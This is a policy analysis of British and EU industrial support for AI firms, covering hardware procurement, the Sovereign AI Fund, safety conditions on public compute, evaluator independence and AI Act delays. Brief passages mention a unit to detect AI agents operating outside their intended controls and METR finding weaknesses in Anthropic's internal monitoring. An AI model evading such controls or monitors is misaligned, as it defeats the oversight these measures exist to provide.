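A young company often needs a customer more than an investor. Hospitals and ministries are reluctant to buy from a supplier with no track record, and the supplier can't build one until somebody buys. A government can help solve this problem by ordering early. With an advance market commitment, it promises to buy a product that is not yet on the market, and the company can use the promise to raise private money.

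Britain is doing this with AI chips. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan*, published in June 2026, promises "over £1.1 billion" of investment, and its main parts add up to £1,118 million.

| Part of the plan | Amount |
|---|---|
| National supercomputer using several types of chip | £750 million |
| Venture fund for hardware companies | up to £150 million |
| Hardware innovation, including a test laboratory | £120 million |
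| Skills | £80 million |
| Hardware security research | £18 million |

Stan (2026), in *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*, points out that the supercomputer takes two-thirds of the money and will not arrive until 2030. Of the supercomputer's £750 million, the government reserved £400 million for specialised chips, starting with a £150 million advance market commitment for chips that run trained models. In the autumn, SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* described a £1.1 billion "sovereignty plan" with £750 million for a supercomputer and domestic chips. The totals match those of the June plan, so this is almost certainly the same money under a new name, and adding the two would count it twice.

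The government had planned to award the £150 million in the summer. *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, won contracts worth £146.8 million in December instead. Fractile had enough money to wait because it had raised £165 million in May, but a smaller supplier might have run out of cash.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's announcement, *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026), forecasts 450 new jobs. That is about £326,000 of orders per job, though the state also gets the chips. If the chips work well, the state will have a cheaper or faster way to run models and depend less on one American supplier. Otherwise, the national supercomputer will contain expensive hardware that is useful mainly for testing. According to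 the plan, only a few places in the world can manufacture the most advanced chips, so British designs will probably still need foreign factories.

The state became a shareholder in OLIX in July and a customer in December, which is an unusual combination. Each government order makes the government's shares more valuable, which is a reason for someone outside the Fund to check the price. The risk to safety regulation is small because chip companies have few safety duties. The same arrangement with a company that trains large models would make the state its owner, customer and regulator at once.

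A second scheme covers software. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced the first four contests in August, on NHS productivity, defence, efficient computing and the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The state can pay part of the price upfront, and winners keep the intellectual property, which suits start-ups well. The state gets a solution to a problem it has chosen, but it may have to pay again to use the product more widely, and many successful pilots never reach that stage. The contest on agent security is the most useful for safety, because it pays firms to build tools that other organisations can use to manage risky agents.

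Some evidence suggests that purchasing rules can help domestic firms. A Harvard Business School study found that France's policy of favouring open-source software in public contracts was associated with a 9–18% annual rise in technology start-ups. But the policy favoured a type of software, regardless of who made it, and other changes in France may explain some of the rise.

Directly favouring national suppliers is harder. The UK is a party to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which restricts discrimination against suppliers from other members, including the United States, on many contracts. In the same Lords exchange in June, the government said that suppliers to its digital marketplace, G-Cloud, are "not selected or excluded purely on the basis of nationality". The £100 million scheme is therefore a fairly small exception to ordinary purchasing, where established foreign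 companies usually have the advantage of size.

### Visas and data

The Fund pays for a company's first ten visas for research staff and promises decisions within one working day. Fees and health charges can come to thousands of pounds per applicant, according to Lewis Silkin's *New sovereign venture fund offers immigration benefits for international AI talent* (2026), so paying for ten visas can save a company tens of thousands. The fast decisions may matter more than the money to a company competing with American salaries. The state gets skilled researchers working in the country, at least until another employer hires them away. Because the state sets most of these charges, it could cut them for every AI researcher. That would also help firms the Fund has not identified, and officials would not have to choose among companies.

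The state can pay for data that many firms will share. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes grants for datasets and automated laboratories that the founders and firms who need them can use. Companies get data that none of them could afford to produce alone, and the government avoids betting on a single firm. The risk is that larger foreign companies make more money from the data than British ones do. Bennett School's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge, recommends intellectual-property rules that prevent overseas suppliers from being the only ones to profit from assets such as NHS data. Health data also raises privacy problems. Granting access under existing law leaves privacy rules unchanged, but a government in a hurry may be tempted to loosen them first.

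### The October 2026 Budget

In October, the Chancellor, John Healey, funded both domestic firms and safety work in the same package. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund and another £120 million for AISI, the body that tests advanced models. On Budget day, the total came to more than £700 million and included a new £40 million unit to detect and respond to AI agents operating outside their intended controls, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026).

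The safety and security items that Koopman lists total £479 million, about eight times the new money for the Fund. Some of this will reach domestic firms, including £25 million through a challenge fund for British AI and cyber-security companies. So the Treasury, at least, did not treat safety and support for industry as competing goals. But even with a larger budget, AISI still needs developers' agreement before it can test their models. Public money can pay for the experts the state would need to enforce safety duties, but Parliament has to create those duties.

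The package also makes the state more dependent on the companies AISI tests. A new laboratory for detecting biological threats gets £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The laboratory probably needs those models, and credits are a cheap way to get access to them. But the government will accept a large benefit from two foreign developers while it decides what duties to place on them.

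### Who counts as domestic

The Fund's rules contain little about ownership, and a company with an American parent can qualify for both compute and contracts. To get compute, a company must show substantial AI research and development in the UK. To compete for the £100 million of contracts, it must be a start-up or small firm that is registered in the UK and builds its AI there.

In July, Darling reported in the *New Statesman* article *Who owns the future?* that more than a third of the companies the Fund had backed were US-owned. His organisation, The New Contract, had obtained the figures through freedom-of-information requests. The government had also attached no conditions to its investments, and Darling argued that this left the state unable to stop the companies from moving abroad or selling themselves to a technology giant.

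Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* lists three share purchases and six compute grants announced by June, so "more than a third" probably means only about four companies. Darling's article doesn't name them or define "US-owned", which could describe very different businesses. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company named in Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026), began as a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet. Odyssey has British founders and a British research team but also operates in California. Other start-ups have an American parent company mainly because American investors prefer one. The Fund seems to recognise this, since it pays the legal fees of firms that want to restructure as UK companies.

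"Helpless" also goes too far, because the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block takeovers in sensitive fields, including AI, on national security grounds. Darling does have a point, though, since the Act doesn't stop a founder from moving the research team to San Francisco. Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing* notes that other national investment funds often ask for commitments to keep research in the country. But private investors pay less for a company that is harder to move or sell, and the best founders may turn down state money with such terms. A milder condition would require a company to repay the value of its compute grant if it left the country.

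The right test of a company's nationality depends on what the government wants. If it wants jobs and skills, where people work matters more than who owns the shares, and an American-owned laboratory in Bristol may be a good investment. If it wants protection against a cut-off, control matters most, because a foreign parent company may have to obey its own government. The Fund pursues both aims with a single set of rules that tests only for the first. Ownership matters less to safety regulation, since Parliament can place duties on any company that works or sells in Britain.

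### Global firms selling sovereignty

Foreign suppliers can benefit from the push for sovereign AI without money from the Fund. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which global technology companies sell governments "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models. In 2024, Nvidia showed its investors a map of its sovereign AI projects around the world. PitchBook's *Sovereign AI* (2025), a research note for investors, recommends AI infrastructure suppliers, calling them the "immediate, primary beneficiaries of state spending".

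The word "sovereign" can easily mislead buyers because it has several meanings. Yew and colleagues use a framework from political science that separates, among others, a state's control over what crosses its borders from its freedom from outside authority. An American company's "sovereign cloud" in a British data centre can provide the first by keeping the data in Britain, but not the second, because American law still binds the company. The cut-off of Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggests a simple test of whether any such product would keep working if the supplier's government ordered the supplier to stop. An open-weight model on the buyer's own machines would pass, at least until the machines needed replacing.

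Yew and colleagues compare these deals to the oil concessions of the twentieth century, in which Middle Eastern governments granted American and British companies exclusive rights over land and lost much of their control over it. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, since the oil companies were buying access to a resource and the AI companies are selling one. Their historical evidence also can't show how dependent any particular buyer will become. One practical step they recommend is measuring how much technology a deal actually transfers to the buyer. A government that skips this step may pay for independence but gain no bargaining power, including over safety duties.

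Even Britain's Hardware Plan relies on a foreign partner. Playground Global, an American firm that is opening its first office outside the United States, is leading the plan's new venture fund and will decide which British companies get the money. This may well be the right choice, because few British investors have comparable experience with chips, and the fund is meant to help British companies grow at home.

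The largest sums may come from competition policy. Amazon and Microsoft control up to 80% of the British cloud market, and Darling cites the competition regulator's finding that restrictive software licences cost Britain at least £500 million a year in overcharges. The Bennett School recommends using competition policy to stop suppliers locking customers in. If the regulator could end the overcharging, British customers would save as much each year as the Sovereign AI Fund had to spend when it opened.

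## Safety conditions on public support and the firms that test for them

A safety condition is a safety duty that a firm accepts by contract in exchange for public money, compute or government purchases. It usually needs no new law, and officials can aim it at risks that a compute threshold misses, such as those from a small model trained on biological data. Britain gives its start-ups capital, supercomputer time and contracts, but its published terms require very little safety work.

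### How to require safety by contract

The state has the most bargaining power before it provides any support and loses some with each payment, so the timing of the terms matters at least as much as the penalties.

The first step is to check eligibility, and agencies can use the application form to ask what a company plans to train, on what data, and whether it will publish the weights. Most applicants will have little to declare, and a firm that makes scheduling software should not have to prove that its product cannot help someone build a weapon.

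The few riskier projects need an expert check before the award. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, already scores proposals on ethics when it allocates time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. But under UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, other applicants do the scoring, and each reviews up to five rival proposals. A fusion researcher may judge scientific ambition fairly but fail to recognise that a biological model is dangerous.

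After the award, the state can release the compute in stages. Under the rules of an earlier UKRI scheme, newcomers on the "Innovator" route spent their first month on trial and got the rest of their hours only after showing that their project was feasible. The same mechanism would work for safety tests.

The next set of duties applies at release, because a test achieves little if a company can fail it and release the model anyway. In an exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told ministers that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. AISI has no power to stop a release, but a contract can create that power over the firms that sign it.

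The last two steps are incident reports and repayment. Long reporting duties are already normal in public research. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the grant terms for Isambard-AI, requires the university to report misconduct investigations within a month and lets the funder request monitoring data for seven years after the grant ends.

The table below shows what such a contract might contain for a start-up that receives 1 million GPU hours to train an open-weight biology model. The terms and numbers are illustrative.

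| Stage | Term |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | The company describes the planned model, its data and its release plans, and names a director responsible for safety. |
| Before the award | AISI screens the plan within 15 working days. Low-risk projects skip the tests below. |
| Milestones | The state releases 250,000 GPU hours at a time. Each block after the first depends on tests of the latest version and secure storage of its weights. |
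| Release | The tester gets 30 days with the finished model. If the model gives substantial help with biological, chemical or major cyber attacks, the company cannot release it until it passes a retest. |
| Incidents | The company reports stolen weights or serious harm within 72 hours, for three years after release. |
| Breach | Late paperwork pauses the compute. If the company hides results or releases a failed model, it repays the market value of every hour used. |
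| Honest failure | A company that reports a failed test owes nothing. |
| Cost | AISI chooses the tester and the state pays. |

The screening step keeps the cost down. The Future Society estimates that tests and paperwork for a model of about this size cost €0.82 million, which is between a third and two-thirds of the value of the whole grant. If every start-up had to do that much, the expense would cancel out much of the state's support.

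Repayment is the weakest of these terms. A failed start-up has no money to return, and a successful one might willingly repay £2 million to release a valuable model on time. The contract cannot solve this by setting a huge sum, because English courts refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. The state could instead ask a court to block the release, and a clear promise in the contract would make an order easier to get. Neither repayment nor a court order can recall open weights after release, so most of the protection has to come from the staged compute and the test before release.

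### What existing terms enforce

Subsidies under the US CHIPS Act have the best-known repayment terms. Recipients must agree not to materially expand chip manufacturing in China and a few other countries for ten years, with exceptions for older types of chip. If a company breaks the agreement, the Commerce Department can recover the whole grant. The department's 2023 rules defined a material expansion of an existing plant as an increase in capacity of more than 5%, which leaves little room for dispute over whether a company has complied. For grants above $150 million, the department also asked for a share of unexpectedly high profits.

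These terms protect national security and the taxpayer rather than AI safety, but they show that large firms will accept strict conditions when the subsidy is big enough. They also show that a government can later negotiate conditions away. In August 2025, the US government converted unpaid grants into a stake of about 10% in Intel, and Intel announced that the repayment and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion it had already received would end. Congress had written the ten-year limit on expansion into the Act, so a department cannot just give it up in a negotiation. Governments should probably write their most important safety conditions into law too.

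The EU's model clauses for buying AI are much closer to safety regulation. The European Commission's network of public buyers published an updated set in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The full version turns AI Act duties into supplier promises on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. A hospital can put these promises in a contract now, before the Act's postponed high-risk duties apply. But the clauses are voluntary, and buyers must add their own terms on payment and liability. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many buyers use them, so their effect is hard to judge.

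Britain's Sovereign AI Fund has published no safety-testing condition. In describing its offer, Sovereign AI says that companies receiving investment or compute must go through due diligence and that it expects them to obey all applicable laws, "including UK copyright law". Individual agreements may require more. But Britain has no general law requiring AI developers to test their models, so expecting companies to obey the law does little to ensure testing.

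The Fund's grants for datasets and automated laboratories follow the same pattern. According to Sovereign AI, assessors score feasibility, impact, governance and value for money, and a separate committee scores strategic fit. Safety is not a separate criterion, though an assessor could consider it under governance. The programme normally pays up to half the cost of a commercial project, but will consider up to 70% if the company meets conditions that include guaranteeing wide access to what it builds. The Fund could offer a higher rate for safety testing in the same way.

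The University of Bristol, which runs Isambard-AI, has the strongest published terms. Its *Access Terms* require users to comply with the EU AI Act "where relevant" and with any British AI laws. Users must supply information when the university checks compliance, and the university can halt a program or close an account. It can therefore act on a breach much faster than a regulator in Brussels could. But the terms also ban commercial use, so the Fund's start-ups presumably have different terms.

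### Firms that do not need the help

Safety conditions on public support bind only the firms that accept it. A start-up that takes free compute would have to submit its model for testing, while a richer competitor could train a more dangerous model with private money and face no such requirement. Used alone, the conditions would burden the domestic firms that the government wants to help without constraining frontier developers. Like a ban on moving abroad, they could also deter the founders with the best private offers.

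The usual proposal is to put safety conditions in purchasing terms, because a public buyer can impose them on every supplier. The British public sector spends roughly £400 billion a year on goods, services and works. AI is a small part of that, but few large technology companies would want to lose all their public sector business. Applying the same terms to every supplier also fits international trade rules better than favouring British ones.

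The United States has already imposed purchasing terms on frontier developers, though for a purpose other than safety. A presidential order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that met its principles of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". Contracts had to make suppliers pay to remove a model if the agency cancelled because the supplier had broken those principles. The order shows that a large buyer can set terms for the biggest AI companies. It also shows that a government can use purchasing to promote its own politics, which is a good reason to limit safety terms to severe, testable harms.

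Purchasing also has gaps. A contract with the NHS covers the product the NHS buys, but may not cover a more capable model that the same company uses internally or sells to consumers. The buyer also needs another supplier, or it can't credibly threaten to walk away. And many public bodies buy AI from a small firm that has built on someone else's model. If every hospital required separate safety tests from that firm, purchasing terms would recreate the fixed-cost problem. A better rule would make the developer of the underlying model produce one set of evidence that all its business customers could reuse.

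Governments can also attach safety conditions to support that global firms need. In 2025 IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed that the US government speed up permits and power supplies for very large data centres, and in return require protection against state-backed hackers. It argued that AI companies spend too little on security because a company that spends more risks falling behind if its rivals don't. Government help could make the spending commercially sensible. The idea is still only a proposal, but a similar condition in Britain could reach foreign developers that would never apply for a compute grant but may want a grid connection.

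### AI assurance as a domestic industry

The tests such contracts require create work for firms that provide AI assurance. The UK government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms in Britain supplied these services, employing 12,572 people and adding about £1 billion to the economy. Only 84 of them specialised in assurance. The other 440 also sold other services, so the £1 billion estimate depends heavily on how much of their business counts as assurance.

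According to the same publication, the sector could reach £6.5 billion by 2035 if government and industry removed the barriers to its growth. That would require growth of about 18% a year for 11 years. The figure is better read as a possibility than a forecast, since demand will depend largely on whether the law requires testing. When the EU postponed its high-risk duties, it also delayed orders for the firms that would have checked compliance.

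Public support for the sector is small. In 2025 the government announced an £11 million innovation fund for AI assurance and began work on professional standards. In evidence to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the computer scientist Wendy Hall also described an AISI-supported network for AI measurement, evaluation and assurance, and a new measurement centre at the National Physical Laboratory. She thought Britain could lead the industry. Measurement may be the most useful thing for the state to fund, because auditors can't certify much until people agree on what to measure.

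The Sovereign AI Fund also lists trust, safety and assurance among its six priority sectors. Sovereign AI argues on its website that Britain does not need to build every model and "can define the conditions under which models are trusted". Testing firms can compete for public contracts through the government's contest on agent security. According to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026), these contracts are worth between £250,000 and £10 million and have no minimum turnover requirement.

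Safety testing is probably the easiest part of the AI industry for a mid-sized country to build. Testing firms need skilled people and access to models, but not a frontier developer's budget. They also gain from strict rules, which gives ministers a domestic business reason to keep those rules. But testing firms make money from checks whether or not the checks prevent harm, so officials should discount their advice accordingly.

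### The argument from trust to adoption

Supporters of assurance often argue that people and businesses will adopt AI faster if they trust it, and will trust it more if someone independent has tested it. Surveys support part of this. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that 72% of people in the UK would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62% about two years earlier.

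Many people evidently use AI systems that they do not trust, however. A 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. A safety certificate would also not solve the problems that British businesses mention first. When the Office for National Statistics asked firms in 2023 what held back their use of AI, 39% cited difficulty finding a use for it, 21% cited cost and 16% cited a lack of skills.

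Better evidence exists that buyers respond to credible test results they can see. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie studied restaurants in Los Angeles after the county began requiring them to post hygiene grades in their windows. Inspection scores rose, and customers' spending became more sensitive to hygiene. AI models are much harder to grade than kitchens, but a hospital choosing between two diagnostic tools is in a similar position to those diners, since it can't inspect the product itself. The argument from trust is fairly convincing for purchases like that one, but it is weak support for a general claim that safety rules will speed up growth.

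### When the tested firm chooses or pays its tester

Trust in a certificate also depends on who pays for it. A tester that relies on a company for income has a reason to be lenient, and the company has a reason to choose a lenient tester. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. Auditors under this system reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants cut their pollution.

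AI evaluation has developed mostly without such protections. In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic pays Accenture. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Faculty, which leads the work, was a London company until Accenture bought it this year. British testing skills can evidently win large contracts, but the profits may go to foreign owners.

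Anthropic's arrangement with METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is different. METR relies on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and there is no sign that Anthropic pays it for this work. Under the terms announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR staff have access similar to an employee's and will publish their risk assessments. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that own its shares or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions.

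The first results show how much the power to redact can matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they must still trust METR for much of the case.

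Critics see a deeper problem in Anthropic's control over access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the terms came out, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also cited METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and doubted that they would meet the standard of independence required of accountants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

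METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to developers to criticise them. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. Still, a tester's integrity is a poor substitute for guaranteed access, especially when the tester is a commercial firm that needs the next contract. A law could give approved testers a right of entry and let a regulator read their unredacted reports. Developers could pay into a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, and the regulator could assign the testers.

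The same reasoning applies to a start-up using public compute. If it picks its own tester, it will be tempted to pick a lenient one. The Sovereign AI Fund may also want the model to pass, because it may own shares in the company. The illustrative contract therefore lets AISI choose the tester, since AISI has no investments to protect.

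## Exemptions, delays and sandboxes granted to help domestic firms

A government can also help firms by easing regulation. It can exempt some firms from a rule, delay the rule for everyone, or let firms test products in a regulatory sandbox. These measures cost the treasury almost nothing, but if the rule was preventing harm, easing it exposes other people, such as patients or job applicants, to that harm. Some rules do little good, though, and can be dropped with little harm.

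### Four tests for a relaxation

Four questions help to separate harmless relaxations from dangerous ones:

1. Who qualifies? Relief that ministers present as help for domestic firms may be open to every company that sells in the country.
2. Does it remove a safety duty or only paperwork? A shorter form about a test is a much smaller concession than permission to skip the test.
3. Does the risk really fall with the size of the firm? If it doesn't, exempting small firms leaves the public exposed.
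4. Does it expire? With an end date, the firms have to argue for keeping the exemption. Without one, everybody else has to argue for ending it.

The case for cutting paperwork is strong. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) cites survey figures suggesting that the smallest British firms spend about 18 times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. The figures cover all regulation, not just AI rules, but they are consistent with the argument that compliance has fixed costs. Some paperwork still matters, because a log of what a medical AI system did may be the only way to find out why it failed.

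Small firms pose less risk than large ones for some kinds of harm but not others. A biased hiring tool with ten customers will treat fewer applicants unfairly than one with ten thousand. But a tool that misreads a patient's scan does that patient the same harm whether its supplier is small or large, and a start-up's open-weight model could help someone build a biological weapon as easily as a large company's could.

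### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use. In June 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament also proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", which the Act now calls general-purpose models. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, written by a campaigner against corporate lobbying, describes these as roughly a due diligence duty. Developers would have had to reduce risks to fundamental rights, check training data for bias and limit environmental damage.

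Two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, fought the plan. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an ally of President Macron, handled Mistral's lobbying. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". Aleph Alpha, a developer in Heidelberg, had funding from SAP and Bosch, and Fortune (2023) called the German government an enthusiastic champion of the company.

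The lobbying seems to have persuaded governments, at least for a few weeks. At a technical meeting of member states on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any regulation of foundation models. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

The three governments then circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the codes would initially carry no sanctions. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* says developers would publish model cards, short documents explaining what a model does. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI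 regulation*, the commitments would bind only companies that signed up, although the proposal called the self-regulation "mandatory".

The governments mainly argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. That argument is reasonable for a hiring tool, where the harm depends on who uses it and for what. It works badly for a model that can help with a cyber attack, because the model has that ability before anyone builds a product on it. Acting on the argument would also have left the start-ups that build those products responsible for faults they had little means of finding. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept their promises. On 28 November, AI experts sent the German government a letter warning against dropping foundation models from the law.

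The proposal fails most of the tests. It would have removed safety duties as well as paperwork, and it set no date for binding duties to begin. It also covered every developer, so OpenAI and Google would have gained from an exemption that two much smaller European start-ups had asked for. The start-ups did have a fair complaint, however, because Parliament's draft put the same duties on every foundation model, however small.

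The final Act addressed that complaint while keeping the rules binding. The deal negotiators reached on 8 December 2023 put light duties on most general-purpose models and heavier ones on models above the compute threshold. It kept part of the three governments' idea by letting developers follow a code of practice to show that they comply, but the Commission can fine companies that break the underlying legal duties.

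At the time, Mistral's public models were far below the threshold. By July 2024 it had released Mistral Large 2, which Epoch AI estimates took twice the threshold amount of compute to train. An exemption for Mistral as a small challenger would have covered a model of that size within eight months.

In February 2024, less than three months after the deal, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral. Microsoft invested €15 million and agreed to sell Mistral's new flagship model, which was not open-weight, through its cloud service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP who had worked on the Act, complained that European lawmakers had been played. Other MEPs asked whether Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied as Europe's independent champion.

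The deal shows how quickly the interests of a domestic champion and a global firm can merge, though it does not prove that Mistral's arguments were insincere. Microsoft's €15 million bought a very small stake, and Britain's competition authority later decided that Microsoft had not gained material influence over the company. Like any start-up, Mistral also needed customers, and Microsoft had many. Aleph Alpha also changed its plans, turning towards helping customers use AI. In September 2024 its chief executive said that having a European language model was no longer enough of a business. A permanent exemption would have stayed in force after the plans that justified it had changed.

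### The 2025 campaign and the Digital Omnibus

European companies tried again in July 2025, this time asking for a two-year pause of the AI Act covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. More than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, signed the open letter to the Commission. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 as scheduled. Mistral had meanwhile agreed to sign the code of practice, so it evidently considered those duties tolerable.

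The Commission changed its position on high-risk systems within five months. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on the AI amendments on 7 May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline for high-risk systems.

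*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, which tell firms in detail how to comply, and the slow appointment of national authorities. This is a much better reason than a general appeal to competitiveness, because a large company can pay lawyers to guess what a vague duty means, while a ten-person firm may have to wait for the standard. It also implies that European institutions created much of the problem by setting deadlines they were not prepared to meet.

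The table shows the main relaxations.

| Change | Who benefits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, start 16 months later | Every provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products start a year later | Every provider | 2 August 2028 |
| Simpler quality-management system | Small and medium-sized firms | No end date |
| Simpler technical documentation | The same firms, plus "small mid-caps" | No end date |
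| Firms must support staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any level of it | Every provider and business user | No end date |
| Fewer AI components count as safety components | Makers of products that contain AI | No end date |

Small and medium-sized firms have fewer than 250 staff and meet limits on turnover or assets, while small mid-caps have fewer than 750 staff. The Omnibus included small mid-caps so that a growing firm would not face the full rules when it hired its 250th employee. This should reduce the clustering of firms just below a size threshold that economists found in France.

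The simpler quality-management system is the best of these changes. Previously only micro-enterprises, with fewer than ten staff, could use it. The full system is the most expensive part of complying for a firm starting from nothing. A small firm using the simpler system can organise its checks differently, but it still has to manage risks, keep logs, provide human oversight and report serious incidents. The change has no end date and doesn't need one, because small firms will always have limited staff.

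The narrower definition of a safety component is harder to judge. It leaves out AI that only assists users or improves performance, unless a failure would endanger people or property. That exception should cover most dangerous cases, but a company has an incentive to describe its product as a convenience feature.

The Omnibus also tightened some controls on companies. It banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and it gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This central authority should make it harder for a developer to seek a sympathetic regulator at home. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the office's wider enforcement role among the Omnibus's eight main changes.

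The duties for frontier models, from evaluation to protection against theft, did not change. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, reminded its members that the AI Office's enforcement powers still began on 2 August 2026, despite the delay to other rules. The companies that signed the 2025 letter therefore got two-thirds of the pause they wanted for high-risk uses and no pause for general-purpose models.

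### Who gains from the delay

The delay helps foreign companies as well as European ones. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* points out that the AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market. An American supplier of hiring software therefore gets the same 16-month delay as a French one.

The European Commission's 2021 estimates give a rough idea of what a start-up selling one high-risk system and a global firm selling 40 would each gain. Each firm needs one quality-management system, plus about €29,000 per product for documentation, oversight and data checks.

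Start-up: €193,000 to €330,000 + €29,000 ≈ €220,000 to €360,000

Global firm: €193,000 to €330,000 + 40 × €29,000 ≈ €1.4 million to €1.5 million

In euros, the global firm postpones four to seven times as much cost as the start-up. But if the start-up has €10 million in revenue and the global firm €10 billion, the start-up postpones 2–4% of a year's revenue (less if it uses the simpler system) and the global firm about 0.015%. The delay therefore helps small firms more relative to their size, but it is wasteful because it also suspends duties for companies that could easily afford them.

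The rules for existing products favour established firms. Under the Omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties, unless the design changes significantly. The 2024 Act makes an exception for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The 16-month delay can therefore exempt other systems permanently.

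A start-up that launches a credit-scoring tool in January 2028 has to comply, while a large supplier that launched a competing tool in November 2027 doesn't. The exemption also gives the supplier a reason not to redesign its tool, even if a redesign would make it safer. Many of these exemptions may not last long because most AI products change often, but a delay meant to help European challengers could still leave some of them worse off than the incumbents. Legislators could have avoided this by also setting a compliance deadline for existing products.

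The EU's delay from August 2026 to December 2027 hurts domestic firms that prepared for the original deadline, because they spent money early and now compete with firms that waited. If a second delay looks likely, it makes sense for every firm to wait again, so the EU needs to publish its standards well before December 2027.

Trade associations for small firms generally welcomed the Omnibus. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) describes the original high-risk duties as disproportionate for small companies and says the changes address several of its members' concerns. But ACT has received much of its funding from Apple, so its position may not fully reflect what start-ups want.

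### Sandboxes in Britain and the EU

A sandbox can relax a rule for a few firms and for a limited time, which makes it safer than a general exemption. Britain and the EU have designed theirs very differently.

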